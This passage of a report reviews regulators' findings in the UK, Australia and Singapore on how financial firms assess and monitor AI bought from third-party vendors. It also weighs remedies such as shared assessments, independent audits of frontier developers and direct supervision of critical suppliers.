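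The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work, its contacts with industry and its own test programmes. For one of these programmes, AI Live Testing, the FCA planned to take about five to ten firms in each of the first two groups (FCA, 2025). Firms apply to join, so those taking part are probably more confident about their AI than most.

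LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three main subjects: the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance, and keeping services running. It says firms had struggled to work out how general rules apply to AI. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on the providers they buy AI from. Examples like these can show that a problem exists, but not how many firms have it.

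The FCA also spoke to about 140 firms in 2025 about cyber threats and new technology. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that firms find it a "challenge" to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own risk framework.

### Australia: 23 licensees, then the largest firms

ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) goes into more detail. ASIC, which regulates financial services and consumer credit in Australia, collected information on 624 uses of AI that 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice had in place or in development in December 2023. ASIC also asked about governance and met 12 of the firms. Only 48 of the uses involved generative AI, so the findings mostly concern older kinds of model, such as those used for credit scoring.

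Third parties developed the models in 30% of the uses, but the typical firm in the review depended on them much more than that. They developed at least half of the models at 13 of the 23 firms, and all of the models at four. The overall figure is lower because the firms with the most AI evidently built most of it themselves.

One firm that bought most of its models could not tell ASIC which AI technique each one used. It explained that "vendors are hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature". It also had no documented process for validating or monitoring these models.

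Another firm used a model built on a third-party platform to score how likely applicants were to default on a loan. About ten months after launch, the firm described the model in an internal report as a "black box" that it had developed with "limited understanding" of the platform. It kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. The report is unusually good evidence because the firm wrote it for its own senior committee and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

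ASIC also found a firm that set the same standards for bought models as for its own. The firm asked suppliers for proof of independent validation, revalidated the models itself, and had a process for getting performance results and notice of changes. ASIC did not test how individual systems affected customers, so its review can't show whether this firm's customers were better off.

The country's other financial regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, looked at a group of large banks, insurers and pension fund trustees in late 2025. APRA (2026) reports that:

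- some relied heavily on one provider for several uses of AI;
- few had shown that they had robust contingency plans or had tested a way to replace a critical provider;
- there was little sign of contract terms on audits, model updates, incidents or changes in how the supplier handles data;
- few monitored their systems continuously for problems such as declining accuracy;
- boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries.

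APRA doesn't say how many companies it examined or what it means by "few". But they were some of the country's largest financial companies, and their problems were similar to those ASIC had found two years earlier in a more mixed group, so size and money alone evidently don't solve them.

APRA has since threatened enforcement against companies that fail to control AI risks. Its standard on operational risk has covered all contracted service providers, including AI suppliers, since 1 July 2026, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Not so fast* (2026). ASIC told firms in a letter of 8 May to strengthen their cyber defences and actively manage third-party risks, according to Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026). It is too early to know whether any of this has changed how firms check their suppliers.

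### Singapore: a review of banks that led to guidelines

In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, examined selected banks to find good practices to share with the industry. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), is therefore a poor guide to how often banks fall short. Most of the banks kept a formal AI inventory that helped them limit each system to its approved uses. The banks were still at an early stage with generative AI and used it mainly to help staff.

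Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* says the review calls for "compensatory testing" of bought AI, meaning extra tests to make up for what a bank can't see about the model. The insurer's test on 300 past cases is an example.

The review led to guidelines, which MAS issued on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that firms are accountable for AI in their services even if a third party develops, operates or provides it.

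Firms have plenty of time to comply with MAS's guidelines. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and the controls over a system's life cycle in October 2028. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the draft gave firms only 12 months for everything and put third-party risks among the life-cycle controls. If the final version also puts them there, the controls on bought AI will start almost four years after MAS published its review, and a vendor could replace the model in its product several times before then.

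### Insurers, small firms and company reports

ASIC and APRA both included insurers but mostly reported on them together with other firms. In one ASIC case that does concern insurance, a firm had introduced a policy of considering whether to tell customers about its use of AI, but had not applied it to an older model that directly affected people making claims. An insurer could easily repeat this mistake if it launched an assistant in April and then, in June, wrote a strict policy that covered only new systems. In their bulletin, US insurance regulators tell insurers to check their AI vendors, but the bulletin doesn't show whether insurers do so.

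Little is known about how small firms assess AI risks. Many of the business surveys leave them out. EY's 2025 survey, for instance, covered only organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. AI use had clearly outpaced governance at two of the 23 firms ASIC reviewed, and both were relatively small. But two firms are far too few to support a general conclusion, and neither used generative AI. A broker with 12 employees may have nobody who can test a model, but it can probably list all its AI tools in an afternoon. Whether the lack of expertise outweighs the advantage of having fewer tools to track is unknown.

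The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed what 1,000 companies in 13 sectors disclose about AI. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports that 48% disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Of those with a strategy, 76% reported oversight by management, but only 41% said they made their AI policies available to employees or required employees to acknowledge them. If the 48% all count as having a strategy, that 41% amounts to only about 20% of the 1,000 companies.

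The true share could be higher, since a company can give its staff a policy without mentioning it in public. Similarly, 97% of companies did not report considering the environmental impact of their AI when deciding to deploy it. Fowler, who works for the foundation, writes that they "failed to consider" it, but some may have considered it without reporting it. Financial, communications and technology companies were more likely to have responsible AI teams than energy and materials companies, perhaps partly because they use more AI. None of these figures is specific to bought AI.

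### The gaps by industry

The table compares these reviews with the surveys of UK financial firms, vendor managers at US financial firms, AI decision-makers and hospitals. A dash means the review or survey has no clear finding. The table omits Singapore because MAS collected good practices rather than gaps.

| | Finding the AI in use | Understanding bought AI | Testing | Monitoring | Replacing a supplier |
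|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial firms | — | 24% report deep knowledge | About half test for data leaks | About half | — |
| Large Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | — | Underlying models can be opaque | Gaps in security testing | Few do it continuously | Few have tested a way to do it |
| ASIC's 23 firms | One had models missing from its register | One couldn't identify all its models' techniques | One had no time to test a vendor's change thoroughly | Weekly at one firm, very limited at another | — |
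| US financial firms | 72% only partly know which vendors use AI | — | — | — | — |
| Large US public companies | 26% can't detect unauthorised agents | — | — | — | — |
| US hospitals | — | — | 71% tested all or most predictive models for accuracy | 47% monitored most models and tested them for accuracy and bias | — |
| Retail, energy and manufacturing, separately | — | — | — | — | — |
| Small firms | — | — | — | — | — |

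The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the industries. A hospital that tests its sepsis model for accuracy and a bank that tests its chatbot for data leaks have each assessed only some of their model's risks.

The evidence is most consistent for weak monitoring, which appears in two countries' financial sectors and in American hospitals. Only APRA reports a finding on replacing suppliers. These sources don't show whether retailers or manufacturers have the same gaps, but they probably do, since they often buy from the same vendors and most have no regulator asking about AI.

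### Four possible causes

One explanation is that providers don't share what buyers need. ASIC's example of the firm with reluctant vendors supports this, as do the low average scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. APRA adds that AI inside other software can hide the underlying model, its training data and the vendor's own suppliers. But the firm with strict standards in ASIC's examples had arranged to get performance results and notice of changes. The companies with the thin contracts that APRA found may have asked for better terms and failed to get them, or may never have asked.

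Buyers may also lack the staff and skills to use the information available to them. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills to assess AI, and that many boards were still developing the knowledge they needed to challenge their managers. In the EY (2025) survey, executives had to choose the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11%, even though managing risk is their job. EY's press release doesn't include the questions, so the figures may count people as wrong for missing one of several correct controls.

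The survey by the Bank of England and the FCA helps separate these two causes. Far more firms reported deep knowledge of AI they had built than of AI they had bought. If a lack of skilled staff were the only cause, firms should have struggled with both, so the difference suggests that access to information matters a lot. The difference doesn't prove this, because people learn about a system by building it, and a firm may buy the systems it doesn't know how to build.

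The third possibility is that launch deadlines outweigh review. ASIC reports that after an outside vendor recalibrated a firm's credit scores, the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that nobody had documented the effect of the change. Of the 14 firms that planned to use more AI, 13 were also planning or carrying out improvements to governance, but only one appeared to have made them first. The firm with the "black box" model planned to expand its use of AI because it feared being "left behind". Many large companies also knowingly bypass their own reviews, so haste is a well-supported cause, and more staff would help only if managers were willing to wait for their reviews.

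Finally, buyers may be repeating checks that none of them can do well alone. Suppose ten insurers use the same claims assistant, and each tests whether it reads the amount on a repair invoice correctly. An insurer that tests 300 invoices and finds no mistakes can put an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. If the ten sets don't overlap and come from the same mix of invoices, pooling them gives 3,000 invoices with no mistakes and lowers the bound to about 0.1%, without any more testing.

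The arithmetic in this argument is sound, but there is little direct evidence of how much duplication occurs or how much it harms the quality of checks. Many companies have a backlog of vendor checks, but a staff shortage could also cause that.

The four causes probably reinforce each other. A buyer with no specialists doesn't know what to ask for, so the vendor has little reason to prepare an answer. When the launch date arrives, the missing answer looks like a reason to accept the risk rather than delay. The insurer could most easily break this pattern by moving the launch date of its claims assistant, because that requires only a decision by its own managers.

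### Whether better governance goes with fewer losses

In a 2025 EY survey of 975 executives, 99% said their organisation had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% said the losses exceeded $1 million. EY puts the average loss at $4.4 million, which it calls a conservative estimate.

These figures are executives' own estimates, and they are hard to interpret. The most common risks were breaking AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). In the summer of 2025, most of the duties in the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect, so some respondents may have been thinking of compliance costs or older laws. Missing a sustainability target is also a very different kind of loss from a customer not receiving $2,000 after a burst pipe.

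The survey can't show much about what prevents losses, because only about ten of the 975 organisations reported none. That is too few to tell whether they had better governance than the rest. A comparison would have to rely on the size of the losses, which a company with poor records can hardly know.

EY links governance to business results. Respondents whose companies monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. The 34% is a relative difference, so if, for example, 45% of the companies without such monitoring reported improved growth, about 60% of those with it would have.

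This shows at most that the two go together. There are several reasons why they might, even if monitoring had no effect on revenue:

- Profitable, well-run companies can afford monitoring and may also grow faster.
- A company that makes a lot of money from AI has more reason to monitor it.
- The same executive answered both questions, and someone who is proud of the AI programme may be generous on each.

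For losses, the bias can go the other way. Suppose two insurers each wrongly refuse 25 customers a month. The one that checks its refusals finds 20 of the mistakes and records the cost of correcting them, while the other finds none and reports no loss. In a survey, the careful insurer would look worse. A large loss may also lead a company to improve its governance, so good governance would appear alongside bad results.

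In a later survey, EY and Oxford Economics asked organisations whether they had stopped their agents' mistakes from taking effect, which is closer to the right question. But few of the organisations had full controls, and all of them judged their own success.

A supervisor could run a much better test by inspecting a randomly chosen half of its insurers this year and the other half next year. In the meantime, it could compare how many complaints about AI decisions an independent ombudsman upholds against each half. The ombudsman's count wouldn't depend on which insurers keep good records. It would still miss customers who never complain, so the supervisor would also need to check a sample of refused claims from both halves.

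### Shared assessments

If duplication is part of the problem, buyers could do some of the work together. In Singapore, 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and others helped MAS develop the AI risk management toolkit that MAS published in March 2026. In Britain, a taskforce of financial firms and authorities has agreed a Shared Responsibility Model. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, describes it as a baseline for managing security risks between AI service providers and financial firms.

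Both projects give firms a common method, which should save time, but each firm still has to do the checks itself. A shared assessment of a particular product would go further, because one competent team could test the claims assistant's filter, read the security reports and track model changes for all the vendor's clients. A group of ten insurers would also have more influence over the vendor than one client paying $240,000 a year.

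The main objection to a shared assessment is that every insurer would depend on it. If the team overlooks a way to extract customers' data, all ten insurers will overlook it, whereas ten separate checks might have found it. A shared test also can't cover each insurer's own policies and customers. Under rules like Singapore's, firms remain accountable for AI they buy, so an insurer could not defend a wrong refusal by pointing to a favourable group report. Sharing makes most sense for the parts of the product that are identical for every client, as long as a few clients keep testing those parts independently.

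### Independent audits of providers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts audit the companies that build the most capable models. The auditors would interview staff and examine confidential material, including the inside of the models and records of how they were trained. They would check the company's claims about safety and security and publish conclusions that outsiders could use. This would address secrecy without requiring providers to publish everything.

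The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them at the first level and could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

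The paper acknowledges that there are too few qualified auditors and that rapid growth could turn audits into box-ticking. To keep auditors independent of the companies they examine, it calls for other ways of paying them and a body to supervise them. It also warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggests that it should lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and may benefit if such audits become common.

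The insurer could learn from an audit whether the model provider protects customers' data and tests new versions properly. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an audit could replace many of the insurer's questions, but the insurer would still need to test the model on its own cases.

### Direct supervision of critical suppliers

Regulators could also examine the largest suppliers directly. A supervisor can demand answers that a single customer would never get, and it can assess what would happen if hundreds of firms lost the same service at once. APRA says its supervision plans include contact with AI suppliers.

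Britain has gone further by creating a special regime for "critical third parties", but was slow to use it. The authorities published the final rules in November 2024. More than a year later, a parliamentary committee asked why the Treasury had not designated any companies and called on it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. On 1 April 2026 Breeden replied that there were still no designations and that Treasury officials were gathering evidence. Before the first designations, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard also pointed out that reliance on a small number of cloud and AI providers was still growing.

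The Treasury's four designations since then meet much of the committee's request on cloud companies, but they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic. Breeden's letter says the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure or disruption of its service threatened financial stability. A reasonable argument for waiting is that many firms use these models through the designated cloud companies and could switch to another model there. That argument gets weaker as firms build more products around one model and fewer of them test a substitute.

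A more basic objection is that the regime is meant to protect the financial system from failures and disruptions, and an assistant that stays online but gives thousands of customers wrong answers about flood damage may never threaten financial stability. Firms might also become less careful once they know regulators are watching their supplier, which would worsen the overreliance the FCA warned about.

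The regime also covers only the financial industry. A hospital that uses the same cloud company may benefit if supervision makes the company's services more reliable, but British financial regulators have no duty to ask whether the hospital could look after its patients during an outage.
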